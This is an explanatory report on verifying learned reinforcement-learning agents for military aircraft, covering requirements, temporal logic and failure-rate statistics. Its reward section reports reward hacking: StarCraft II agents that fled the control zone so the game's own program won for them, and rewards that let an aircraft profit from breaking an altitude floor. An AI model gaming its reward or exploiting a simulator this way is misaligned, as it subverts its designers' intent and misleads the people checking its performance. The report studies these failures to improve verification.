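# Verifying the behaviour of learned agents for high-risk military use

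## Learned agents and what it means to verify one

A learned agent is a controller that chooses its actions using a policy learned through reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Instead of specifying what the agent should do in each situation, engineers write a scoring rule, let the program practise, usually in a simulator, and keep the behaviour that scores best. This method suits tasks such as air combat, where experts can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can describe it. Armed forces now fly such agents on test aircraft. The people who fly beside these aircraft, and the officials who decide whether they may carry weapons, need reasons to rely on the agents. Verification, which means checking that an agent meets its stated requirements, provides some of those reasons.

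In an invented example, a learned policy flies an uncrewed wingman that accompanies a crewed fighter. Its job is to hold the positions that the fighter's pilot requests, while staying inside an assigned area, above an altitude floor and at least a set distance from other aircraft. The policy could fly with great skill and still break any of these limits, so a demonstration of skill is weak evidence that it keeps them.

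### How an agent learns

Reinforcement learning describes every task as a series of steps. At each step, the world is in some state. For the wingman, the state includes the position, speed and heading of every nearby aircraft, the fuel left and the wind. The agent observes some or all of the state and takes an action, such as changing the throttle or bank angle. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes.

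Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the usual formal version, a Markov decision process ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S and A are the sets of states and actions. P gives the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, R is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In the standard discounted form, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

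r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the next, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward that comes a hundred steps later counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

*Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA paper (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017), illustrates the process with a toy example, a learned controller for an automatic gearbox. Its state consists of the car's speed, the engine speed in steps of 500 revolutions per minute, and the current gear. It can shift up, shift down or stay in gear. The controller receives a large reward, divided by the time taken, for reaching 30 metres per second, and small rewards for speed along the way. It receives a penalty if it has not reached that speed after 40 seconds, and another for any shift that would break the gearbox. At each step it usually takes the action with the highest estimated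 value so far, but with a small fixed probability it tries one at random. The algorithm then updates its estimate of that action's value in that state. The estimates settle over many episodes, each of which is one run from start to finish.

The gearbox has fewer than two thousand states up to its target speed, if speed is counted in whole metres per second, so a table can hold all the estimates. The wingman's positions and speeds vary continuously, so no table could list them. Its policy is therefore a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little so that the network's outputs earn more reward. This takes a great deal of practice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) says that learning a single Atari video game takes weeks of play in real time. Early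 attempts are also close to random and would crash a real aircraft, so training takes place in a simulator, where crashes do no damage and time can run fast.

The reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want. Suppose the wingman earns one point for each second in position and loses fifty whenever it dips below the altitude floor. A dip that leads to two more minutes in position earns 120 points, which more than offsets the penalty. Leike and colleagues point out that later rewards can compensate for a large penalty, so blocking an action can work better than discouraging it. A high score therefore does not prove that the wingman stays above the floor.

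### Why ordinary software checks transfer badly

In conventional safety-critical software, a reviewer can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Van Wesel and Goodloe add that civil aviation also relies on conservative design, predictable surroundings, and trained people who step in when something unforeseen happens that the automation can't handle. A learned agent undermines all of this, and it often replaces the person who used to step in.

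The most obvious loss is a rule that engineers can read. An engineer can read the gearbox controller's table to check that it never shifts down in first gear. An engineer can print out the wingman's weights too, but cannot tell from them why the aircraft banks left. Leike and colleagues called deep networks "mostly black boxes", and the term is still in use. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025), a plan for building operators' confidence in a satellite agent in stages, includes a sampling method to reverse-engineer the "black box" from its responses.

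The closed loop, in which the agent's actions change what it observes next, is harder to deal with. A program that labels photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next, so a fixed set of photographs can test it fairly. But the wingman's turn determines where it will be in ten seconds and which aircraft it will meet there, so a retrained policy will fly into situations that the old test flights never covered. Van Wesel and Goodloe explain that an engineer can verify statements about a frozen policy of the form "from all states in this set, never do this action". Statements about sequences of actions also need a model of the environment, because without one any action could lead to any state. A guarantee about the wingman's whole flight therefore depends on both the policy and the environment model, and a fault in either can invalidate it.

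Small errors also add up. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still end up violating safety. If the wingman descended one metre per second faster than it should in a certain kind of haze, each command would look harmless to a check on single commands, but after ten minutes the aircraft would be 600 metres too low. A tiny error rate per decision does not by itself show that a flight will be safe, because a flight involves so many decisions. At ten decisions a second, an hour's flight contains 36,000. If one in 100,000 were dangerously wrong, and the errors were independent, about 30% of hour-long flights would contain at least one. The true share would probably be lower, because one moment in flight resembles the next, so real errors tend to cluster and the same number would fall in fewer flights.

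The NASA account raises two more difficulties that apply to any armed system. First, an agent that keeps learning after release keeps changing, and each change can invalidate earlier checks. Freezing the policy prevents this, and the wingman's developers do so before the aircraft flies. Second, every check rests on assumptions, which van Wesel and Goodloe sort into layers covering the environment, the platform and its sensors, the training data, and the algorithm. For the gearbox, they assume, among other things, that slopes are no steeper than 20% and that sensor readings are accurate to within 5%. If an assumption about the environment fails, the ones that depend on it can fail too, as would happen if ice formed on the wingman's airspeed sensor. A claim about an agent must therefore state the agent's operating conditions, the range of situations in which it is supposed to work and for which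 the evidence holds.

### Verification, reliability and trust

Verification means checking whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking whether those requirements are right for the intended use. Suppose the wingman's altitude floor is a height above sea level. Tests and proofs might verify that the aircraft never goes below it, but the aircraft could still hit a hill. Validation should have revealed that the requirement ignores terrain.

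Not all writers use "verification" and "validation" this way. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) adopts an older software definition under which validation checks a finished system against its specified requirements, which is close to what verification means above. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework, follows the international standard and ties validation to requirements "for a specific intended use".

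Reliability, in the international definition that NIST also quotes, is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. Engineers express it as a probability, which is meaningless unless both the interval and the conditions are stated. For example, a wingman that is 99.9% reliable per decision can fail far more often than one that is 99.9% reliable per flight, because each flight involves many decisions.

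A demonstration is a small number of successful runs under conditions its organisers chose. It can show that a task is possible and expose gross faults, but it provides little evidence about reliability. An agent that fails on one flight in fifty will still complete twenty flights in a row without failure about two times in three, and organisers seldom choose the weather or opponent most likely to make the agent fail.

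*Trust in automation*, a much-cited 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude that guides how far people rely on a machine when it is too complex to understand fully. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, regardless of how anyone feels about it. David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that works for the Pentagon, defines it in three parts in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021). A system is trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well when used correctly, dependably avoids doing undesirable things when used correctly, and will dependably be used correctly by the people who work with it.

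The last part makes the line between person and machine less clear. A self-driving car that suddenly needs its driver to act decisively after hours of boredom fails Tate's test however well it steers, because people are bad at that kind of monitoring. But the distinction still holds where it matters most. An operator's confidence is not evidence that the wingman keeps its distance, and evidence that it does will not by itself give the operator the right level of confidence.

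People can trust an agent more or less than its reliability warrants. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, borrow the older terms misuse, for relying on an agent too much, and disuse, for relying on it too little. Trust is calibrated when reliance matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A pilot with calibrated trust might leave the wingman alone over open sea in daylight and watch it closely among hills at night. The definition is based on reliance, which an observer can measure, because people's reports of their own trust do not always match what they do.

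Tate adds that the authority permitting a system's use must itself have justified confidence that the system is trustworthy. He compares the present with the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear.

### What makes military use high-risk

The British defence guidance *Principles into Practice* lists loss of life, strategic disadvantage and breaches of international law among the possible results of failure. A software update cannot undo a mistaken strike or a collision with the crewed fighter. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) had already considered that commanders might one day give machines the authority to make lethal decisions in hostile and complex surroundings.

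War also adds an opponent. Van Wesel and Goodloe explicitly assume that no adversarial forces are working against their gearbox algorithm. That is reasonable for a gearbox, but combat by definition involves an adversary. This changes how to interpret a failure rate. If the wingman misbehaves in one situation in a million, that may be good enough when situations arise by chance, but the average doesn't matter if an enemy has found that one situation and can cause it deliberately.

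Data is also scarce. Wars between well-equipped air forces are infrequent and unpredictable, and exercises are an imperfect substitute because the opposing side follows safety rules and has no reason to reveal its best tactics. Developers must therefore rely on simulators, in which the enemy behaves as they imagine it would.

Operating conditions also change as new jammers appear, tactics shift, or a squadron moves from desert to coast. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, 2025), an account of Air Force research on learned satellite control, lists brittleness and inflexibility among the barriers to trust, along with uncertainty and opaqueness. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that test evidence comes from a particular system, under particular conditions, sampled points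 and measures, and supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as each of these matches reality. Their paper covers command software built on large AI models and excludes classical machine learning, so its detailed findings do not carry over to a flight controller. This principle still applies, though, and combat makes each of these matches harder to maintain.

### From a list of hopes to an order of work

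The idea that trained agents need a separate effort to establish trust dates back to at least 2018, when Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed a way to train agents from human feedback and asked how anyone would know that it had worked. They named five ways to establish that trust. Testing, interpretability (making the network's workings understandable to people) and formal verification (mathematical proof that a model meets a specification) apply most directly to an agent already trained. The other two, careful design choices and theoretical guarantees for the learning algorithm, apply earlier in its development, and Leike and colleagues saw a "dire lack" of such guarantees for deep networks. They also hoped for safety certificates that could convince an outsider, such as a score on a secret test suite held by a third party or a proof that a machine can check.

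Leike and colleagues were optimistic about formal verification. They thought it might soon work for learned policies of practical size, because researchers had already verified networks with over a million parameters. A year earlier, van Wesel and Goodloe had judged such proofs impractical or impossible in most cases, and suspected that monitoring the system while it runs might be the only option. Eight years on, each side was partly right. Marzari and colleagues find that tools for checking single decisions are now mature, but that the amount of computation required still severely limits checks on whole flights in the closed loop. They still consider the lack of rigorous guarantees the main limit on using such agents where the stakes are high.

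A team verifying the wingman today would therefore combine methods. It would start by making the requirements precise, since nobody can test or prove a vague one. It would then run many simulated flights to estimate how often the agent breaks the requirements, and search deliberately for rare failures that random flights miss. It would try to prove that the agent meets the most important requirements. Tests and proofs both leave gaps, so the team would fit the aircraft with a simpler safeguard that can overrule the policy before moving from the simulator to live flight. The operators would have to learn when they can rely on the wingman and when they can't. Finally, an authority outside the team would weigh the evidence and decide whether the aircraft may enter service, and for which missions.

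## Writing requirements an agent can be checked against

A fighter pilot can tell a human wingman to cover the left side and keep out of the way, and the wingman will know from experience things like how close is too close. A learned policy has only what it acquired in training, so the developers must turn the instruction into properties, which are requirements precise enough to check by test or proof. "Keep out of the way" might become "stay at least 150 metres from every other aircraft". This doesn't capture the whole instruction, because a wingman 200 metres away can still block the pilot's shot. But two engineers who look at the same flight recording will agree on whether the wingman met the requirement.

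### Choosing the operating conditions

No aircraft can keep its distance in every possible situation, so the developers also state the operating conditions in which it must do so. For the wingman these might be winds up to 15 metres per second, no more than four other aircraft nearby, working satellite navigation, and an assigned area of a certain size and shape. Testers use the list to decide which situations to sample, and a squadron uses it to see which conditions the evidence covers. Listing only mild conditions makes the tests easier to pass, but it leaves out the bad weather in which a commander may need the aircraft most.

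A test pilot who has flown with the US Air Force's new uncrewed wingmen argues in a 2026 article for War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that tasks should be classed by how hard they are for the agent rather than by mission, which is how pilots would probably list them. In the pilot's example, an agent trained for close air support over a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support over an area of another shape. If so, the list should include the shape of the area, and the name of the mission may not matter much.

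Operating conditions also open a loophole, because a requirement that applies only within them can't be broken outside them. If the requirement is "If the wind is below 15 metres per second, the wingman keeps its distance", a wingman that flew into stronger wind and hit the fighter would not have broken it. The developers need a second requirement for what the wingman does when it leaves those conditions, such as "when the wind exceeds the limit, turn for home within 30 seconds". This works for wind, which the aircraft can measure, but not for an enemy tactic that nobody has seen before.

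### Finding the hazards

Safety engineers usually decide which rules to write by starting from the harm and working backwards. Engineer Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, whereas older methods look for chains of broken parts. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of what controls what, look for control actions that would be unsafe, work out why those actions might occur, and write requirements to prevent them.

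In this method, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Being too close to the fighter is a hazard for the wingman. A gust of wind is not, because it is part of the environment, and neither is being airborne, because the wingman must fly to do its job. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The wingman might fail to turn away when the fighter crosses its path, turn away when nothing is there, turn too late, or straighten out before it is far enough away.

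The diagram is where a learned agent causes trouble. A conventional autopilot has separate parts for navigation, stability and obstacle avoidance, and an analyst can draw each one. A learned policy is a single network, which leaves almost nothing to draw. The US Army has funded an adaptation under a contract concerned with armaments. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides, lay out seven stages:

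1. Write the requirements.
2. Choose an algorithm and build the simulation.
3. Write the reward, the cost functions and the safety requirements.
4. Train the agent.
5. Evaluate it.
6. Compare the trained agents and qualify one.
7. Integrate it into the larger system and use it, which will generate new requirements.

The same Army programme also produced a related process for machine learning in general, which covers the data sets as well. *Machine Learning Qualification Process and Impact to System Assurance*, by Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, describes this process.

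Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) describe the hazard analysis inside the process in a separate paper, *RL-STPA*. They keep Leveson's opening step but replace the control diagram with a division of the mission into subtasks, mostly by phase. The agent trains on the whole mission, and the analysts then test it on each subtask separately. They vary the wind, sensor noise and control delays to see when any of the four kinds of unsafe action appear. They respond to each finding by limiting how the agent may operate or changing its training, then repeat the analysis.

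Their case study is a simulated quadcopter that delivers a package in a forest. It must fly no faster than 15 metres per second, keep at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and drop the package within 0.5 metres of the target. The team trained it for 20 million steps, divided the mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. In each run the drone had to fly from one side of a tree to the other. It succeeded in all 20 runs in still air and every time in a light breeze. The success rate fell to 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it was 90%. The team attributed most of the failures to evasive manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong.

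In still air, the drone got past the tree in all 20 runs, but it came closer than 0.25 metres, which broke the team's own requirement but didn't affect the success rate because "success" counted only arrival. Slides from the year before say instead that the drone kept its minimum separation in the baseline, and neither document explains the difference. The paper judges the agent safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second. That conclusion doesn't follow if the separation rule is a real requirement, since the drone had already broken it in calm air.

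The team's proposed remedies were more training in wind and a penalty for flying too close. According to the slides, wind training raised success from 55% to 95%, but the paper leaves the retraining results for later work, and neither source includes a figure for separation after retraining. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge other limits. People must designate the subtasks by hand, so the quality of the analysis depends on how well they divide the mission. The method finds correlations between conditions and failures without explaining the network's decisions, needs a lot of computing, and depends on a faithful simulator. It also can't guarantee that the list of hazards is complete.

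### The wingman's rules in symbols

Suppose that a similar analysis of the wingman has produced three hazards: leaving the assigned area, flying too low and flying too close to another aircraft. The rules against them, in words, are:

1. Throughout the flight, the wingman stays inside its assigned area.
2. Throughout the flight, it stays at least 300 metres above the ground.
3. Throughout the flight, it stays at least 150 metres from every other aircraft.

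Each rule combines a threshold with a statement about time. Temporal logic is a notation for such statements. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe its two most useful forms for robots. Linear temporal logic, which came from the checking of computer programs, adds "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Signal temporal logic extends this to measured quantities and clock time. In signal temporal logic the rules are:

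1. □[0,T] (b(t) ≥ 0)
2. □[0,T] (h(t) ≥ 300)
3. □[0,T] (d(t) ≥ 150)

The square □ means "always", and [0,T] is the period from the start of the flight to its end at time T. At any moment t in that period, h(t) is the height above the ground in metres, and d(t) is the distance to the nearest other aircraft. Every statement in signal temporal logic compares a number with a threshold, so "inside the area" is expressed using b(t), the distance to the nearest edge of the area, which is positive inside and negative outside. The developers join the three rules with ∧, which means "and", to require all of them at once.

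Engineers already write drone rules this way. *SpecGuard* (2024), a paper on drones that recover from physical attacks, includes G(altitude(xₜ) > b), where G is another symbol for "always", xₜ is the drone's state and b is its minimum altitude. Functions in the drone's autopilot software supply the measurements. The source of the measurements matters for the wingman too. If h(t) comes from a terrain map that can be wrong by 40 metres, a reading of 300 may mean a true height of 260, so the rule needs a larger margin.

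Signal temporal logic also gives each flight a robustness score, which measures by how much it kept or broke a rule. For the height rule, the score is the lowest value of h(t) − 300 during the flight. A wingman whose lowest height was 340 metres scores +40, and one that dipped to 290 scores −10. A pass or fail result would not distinguish a flight that stayed well above 300 metres from one that only just did.

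The wingman could satisfy all three rules by circling alone in a far corner, so the developers need a rule about its job as well:

□[0,T] (q(t) ⇒ ◇[0,30] (e(t) ≤ 50))

Here q(t) means that the pilot requests a position at time t, e(t) is the wingman's distance from that position, ⇒ means "if … then", and ◇[0,30] means "at some moment in the next 30 seconds". In words, whenever the pilot requests a position, the wingman gets within 50 metres of it in the next 30 seconds.

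Some requirements don't fit these logics. "The wingman must always have some way home" is about all the flights that could follow from a given moment, but linear temporal logic describes one flight at a time. For such requirements, *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) uses computation tree logic, which has separate symbols for "along all paths" and "along at least one path".

### Why a high reward is not enough

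One bad second breaks an "always" rule, but a reward can make up for it later, as with the wingman's profitable dip below its altitude floor. The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, a contest of simulated F-16 dogfights run for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, provide a military example with published formulas. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. An aircraft that went below 1,000 feet lost the fight. In training, the agent received a penalty for low flying:

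−4 × [1 − S(h)], where S(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 1300)/20))

Here h is the height in feet. The penalty is close to zero at 1,500 feet, −2 at 1,300 and almost −4 at 1,200. It hardly changes below that, even when the aircraft crosses the 1,000-foot floor. The part of the agent that chose between manoeuvres could also earn up to 5 points per step for a well-aimed shot. A perfect shot at 1,100 feet therefore scores about +1 if the opponent has no shot in return, while a step at a safe height without a shot scores zero or less. This scoring may be sensible for winning dogfights, but the total score is a poor measure of how often the aircraft crosses the floor. The team tracked floor strikes separately.

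The team found two other effects that a single score would have hidden. Each manoeuvring policy had learned to avoid the floor, but the team feared that switching between policies could still take the aircraft too low, so it added the height penalty to the selecting part as well. The reward for two of the policies ignored the angle of approach, so they learned to attack from every side, including head on. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who built the simulation, warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that frequent rewards based on expert knowledge are prone to encourage unintended behaviour. Zhang, Xu and colleagues give a similar warning in *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a RAND study of air mission planning, and say that reward functions must capture risk and intent accurately.

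*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward is hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward, meaning what the designers actually want. Most practical rewards are hackable to some degree.

Agents can also exploit the simulator itself. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of such cases, including one from small-scale battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Researchers trained a team of agents to defeat an opposing army. The reward rose and training seemed to be going well, but when the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the zone in which they could control their units. The game's built-in combat program then took over the units and fought well enough to win. The researchers changed the boundary to prevent this. StarCraft is not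 a military simulator, but *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), which tested agents for army command in both a game and a battlefield simulator, also warns that agents sometimes exploit loopholes in a simulator's dynamics.

The StarCraft agents met the requirement "the opposing army is defeated", but they would have failed the requirement "the learned policy gives every order until the battle ends". Only someone who had thought of the second requirement, or watched the battles, would have known that anything was wrong.

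### The closed corner

In the War on the Rocks article, an agent is flying a routine combat patrol when one corner of its area becomes unavailable. A human would fly nearly the same route. The agent now has many more options, and it may cut the corner to cover more ground instead of flying along the boundary. The operator then has to decide whether this is a clever choice or an error.

The written requirement that would settle the question depends on where the agent cuts. If it flies through the closed corner, the boundary rule is enough, provided that b(t) is the distance to the current boundary and the aircraft has received the new boundary. This could plausibly happen because a straight line between two permitted points always stays inside a rectangle, but can pass through forbidden airspace once a square notch is cut out of one corner. An agent trained only on rectangles may never have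 met this problem, so the operating conditions should include the shape of the area.

If the agent stays inside the new boundary but leaves part of the open area unvisited, the boundary rule has nothing against it. The developers would need a rule about the purpose of the patrol, for example that the wingman's sensors cover every square kilometre of the open area at least once in any 20 minutes:

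□[0,T] ◇[0,1200] sₖ(t), for every square k

where sₖ(t) means that the sensors cover square k at time t, and 1,200 is 20 minutes in seconds. An agent that cuts the corner and still satisfies this rule has found a better route. One that breaks it has made an error, even if the flight looks tidy. And if other crews rely on the wingman to follow the edge, that needs a third rule, about the route itself. The pilot wants a manual that would help operators to judge such surprises, but no manual can settle this one unless somebody has written down what the patrol is for.

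The pilot also describes the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold an altitude and a speed inside a defined area, and it made what the pilot calls an inappropriate turn. The pilot stepped in and commanded a planned heading to reduce the chance of an unexpected turn that might cause a mid-air collision. The article does not report that the aircraft left its area. If it stayed inside, the missing requirement was about predictability, perhaps that the wingman announce each turn ten seconds in advance.

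### Requirements that resist a formula

Distances and times are easier to measure than excessive harm or hostile intent. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. No instrument can measure whether harm is excessive, and two conscientious officers can disagree about it. Judging hostile intent means guessing what another person plans to do. Someone could fairly object that a method built on thresholds will cover whatever is easy to measure and miss what matters most.

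One option is to leave these judgements to a person. The test pilot expects that an agent might one day control the aircraft from engine start to landing, except for target selection and weapon employment. The requirement then becomes "the wingman never releases a weapon without a human command for that target", which is easy to write as a formula. But the judgement is no easier for a person, and handing it over helps only if they have the time and information to make it. The requirement also misses some threatening behaviour, because a wingman that flies straight at another aircraft may look hostile without releasing anything.

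Another option is a cautious substitute, such as a ban on weapon release within a set distance of listed hospitals and schools. Developers can check that an agent follows this rule, and the rule will prevent some unlawful attacks, but an attack that complies with it may still be unlawful.

A requirement can also be easy to formalise but depend on a label that is hard to apply correctly. "Engage only if the target is hostile" takes one line of logic, but following it depends on whatever labels targets "hostile". Nodari and Cerutti (2023) measured the effect of wrong labels in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, a study with US military funding. They trained agents in two small grid worlds, with a perfect formal description of each task, and the agents succeeded in 100% of test runs. Then they corrupted the labels the agents used to identify which events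 had occurred. With 30% of the labels at risk of corruption, success fell to about 61% in one world. It was still about 97% in the other, but in every failure the agent had gone to the wrong target. These worlds are far simpler than combat, and the noise was random, whereas an enemy would choose which labels to corrupt.

The objection therefore applies to any claim to have formalised proportionality or hostile intent, but not to the wingman's rules on area, height and distance. Those rules are worth checking no matter who makes the decisions about weapons.

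### A valid proof of the wrong thing

A correct proof can still fail to protect people, because it covers only the formula and the model that the engineers supplied. Even in simple cases, the formula can differ from the written requirement. *Co-design of Control and Planning for Multi-rotor UAVs with Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) gives an example in which two drones must stay at least 0.2 metres apart "along every axis of motion". The accompanying formula uses the largest of the differences along the axes, so it holds whenever the drones are at least 0.2 metres apart along any one axis. Two drones ten metres apart at the same height satisfy the formula but violate the written requirement. The formula is the more sensible version here, but proving it would not establish the written requirement, and in another case the formula could be the worse version.

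For the wingman, the most dangerous gap is probably in d(t), the distance to the nearest other aircraft. Suppose the engineers define it as the distance to the nearest aircraft that the wingman's sensors have detected. They might then correctly prove that d(t) never falls below 150 metres, but the wingman could still collide with an aircraft that its sensors had missed.

The model can be incomplete too. A model of the wingman that leaves out gusts, for example, could support a proof only about flight in still air. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), a guide to building a safety case for learned agents, includes a vehicle example in which the verification team ran 5,000 trials to estimate how likely each change of state was, then checked a simplified model built from those estimates. The results agreed with the team's tests. The guide advises teams to assess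 whether such a model still captures the important elements of the system.

No procedure guarantees a complete set of requirements, but developers can easily check for missing ones. They can show pilots simulated flights that satisfy every written rule and ask in which of them they would refuse to fly beside the agent. The StarCraft researchers discovered their agents' trick in much the same way, by watching the battles instead of the reward.

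## Estimating how often an agent fails

Once the developers have written the wingman's rules, a computer can check each recorded flight against them and mark it as a pass or a failure. The developers can then estimate how often the wingman fails. Suppose they will accept at most one failure in 10,000 sorties, where a sortie is one flight from take-off to landing and a failure is any breach of the rules on area, height or distance. If they fly some sorties and record no failures, the strength of that evidence depends mainly on how many sorties they flew.

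### The bound from failure-free flights

Let p be the probability that the wingman fails on a given sortie. It gets through one sortie with probability 1 − p. If the sorties are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others, it gets through n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely, so engineers usually rule out every value of p that would give the clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value they can't rule out is the solution of

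(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 sorties without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. To lower that upper bound to one in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 sorties without a failure.

This is a 95% upper confidence bound, which means that if every policy the team tested were worse than its limit, the method would wrongly pass at most 5% of them. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

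One failure changes the sum, because the team must now count both the clean records and the records with a single failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 4.74/n, so a team that sees one failure in 30,000 sorties can claim only that the failure rate is below about one in 6,300. Supporting the original limit takes about 47,400 sorties if the plan allows one failure and about 63,000 if it allows two.

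The team has to choose its test plan before it starts. If it plans 30,000 sorties and extends the test to 47,400 only when it sees a failure, a policy that fails once in 10,000 sorties gets two chances to pass, and it passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Restarting the count after each failure without changing the policy is much worse, because the same policy is certain to eventually fly 30,000 sorties in a row without a failure, after about 190,000 sorties on average.

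### What public demonstrations support

Lockheed Martin's press release *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent flew 27 intercepts of a live jet in eight flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16. If all 27 intercepts succeeded and were independent, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/27), or about 10.5%.

The intercepts were probably not independent, because those on the same flight share the weather, the crew and the condition of the sensor. If every intercept on a flight succeeded or failed together, the 27 results would carry no more information than eight, and the failure rate could be about 31%. The right figure is probably between that and the one that assumes independence. Assessors can also include their doubt about independence in the calculation, as Salako and Zhao argue in *The Unnecessity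 of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

Both figures hold only if no failures went unreported. Lockheed Martin gives the number of intercepts but not the number of attempts, and the Air Force's account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler), gives neither. If the agent had also failed three times, making 27 successes in 30 independent attempts, the bound would be about 24%. The bounds also apply only to the conditions flown, which were one type of target at one test base in one month.

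The same arithmetic applies to wins. An agent that beats a human pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights has shown a win probability above about 55%, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. An equally good agent would win 5–0 about once in 32 contests. The result also doesn't measure whether the agent flies safely. According to The Washington Times (2024), the agent that won all five simulated matches against a human had not yet been trained on the rules that keep pilots safe.

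The 27 intercepts show that an agent can do the task with live sensor data. But a commander who wants to send the aircraft out every day for a year needs a failure rate, and so few intercepts are consistent with a very wide range of rates.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Civil aviation sets a far stricter limit than one in 10,000, usually fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours for an airliner. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this limit as reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. However, they doubt that anyone could show that software meets it.

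Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long the test would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures, so a test of one copy would take about 1.1 million years to produce its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

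They also examine two apparent solutions. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from an experiment in which engineers removed a program's faults one at a time, reducing its failure probability per input from 0.98 to less than 0.001. According to the trend, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. This approach suits a learned policy even less, because engineers can't remove a single fault from a neural network without affecting the rest of it.

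The other way to shorten testing is to run the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli reply that a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second and usually needs most of its computer's capacity to keep up, which leaves little to run it faster. Checking whether each output was right can also take longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion through Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it as results come in. For an observer who begins with no knowledge of the rate, the probability that a system survives another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is

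t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours. A favourable prior shortens the test, but almost all of the observer's confidence then comes from the prior. In one published example, an observer who wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must believe the system has roughly that chance before the test begins.

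The wingman's limit is much less strict. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection against the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs that help protect against the system's own faults. Even so, a test fleet that flew ten sorties every day would need more than eight years to complete 30,000.

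Simulation has weakened the 1993 argument that testing would take too long. A hundred computers, each running a hundred times faster than real time, could complete 30,000 hour-long sorties in three hours. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could complete the three billion hours needed for the airliner's limit in about four months. But the results would apply to the real aircraft only if the simulator were accurate about events that happen once in a billion hours, and nobody has observed enough of those to check. The 1993 argument therefore still holds for extreme reliability, although the obstacle is now the simulator's accuracy more than the length of the test.

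### Adding prior evidence

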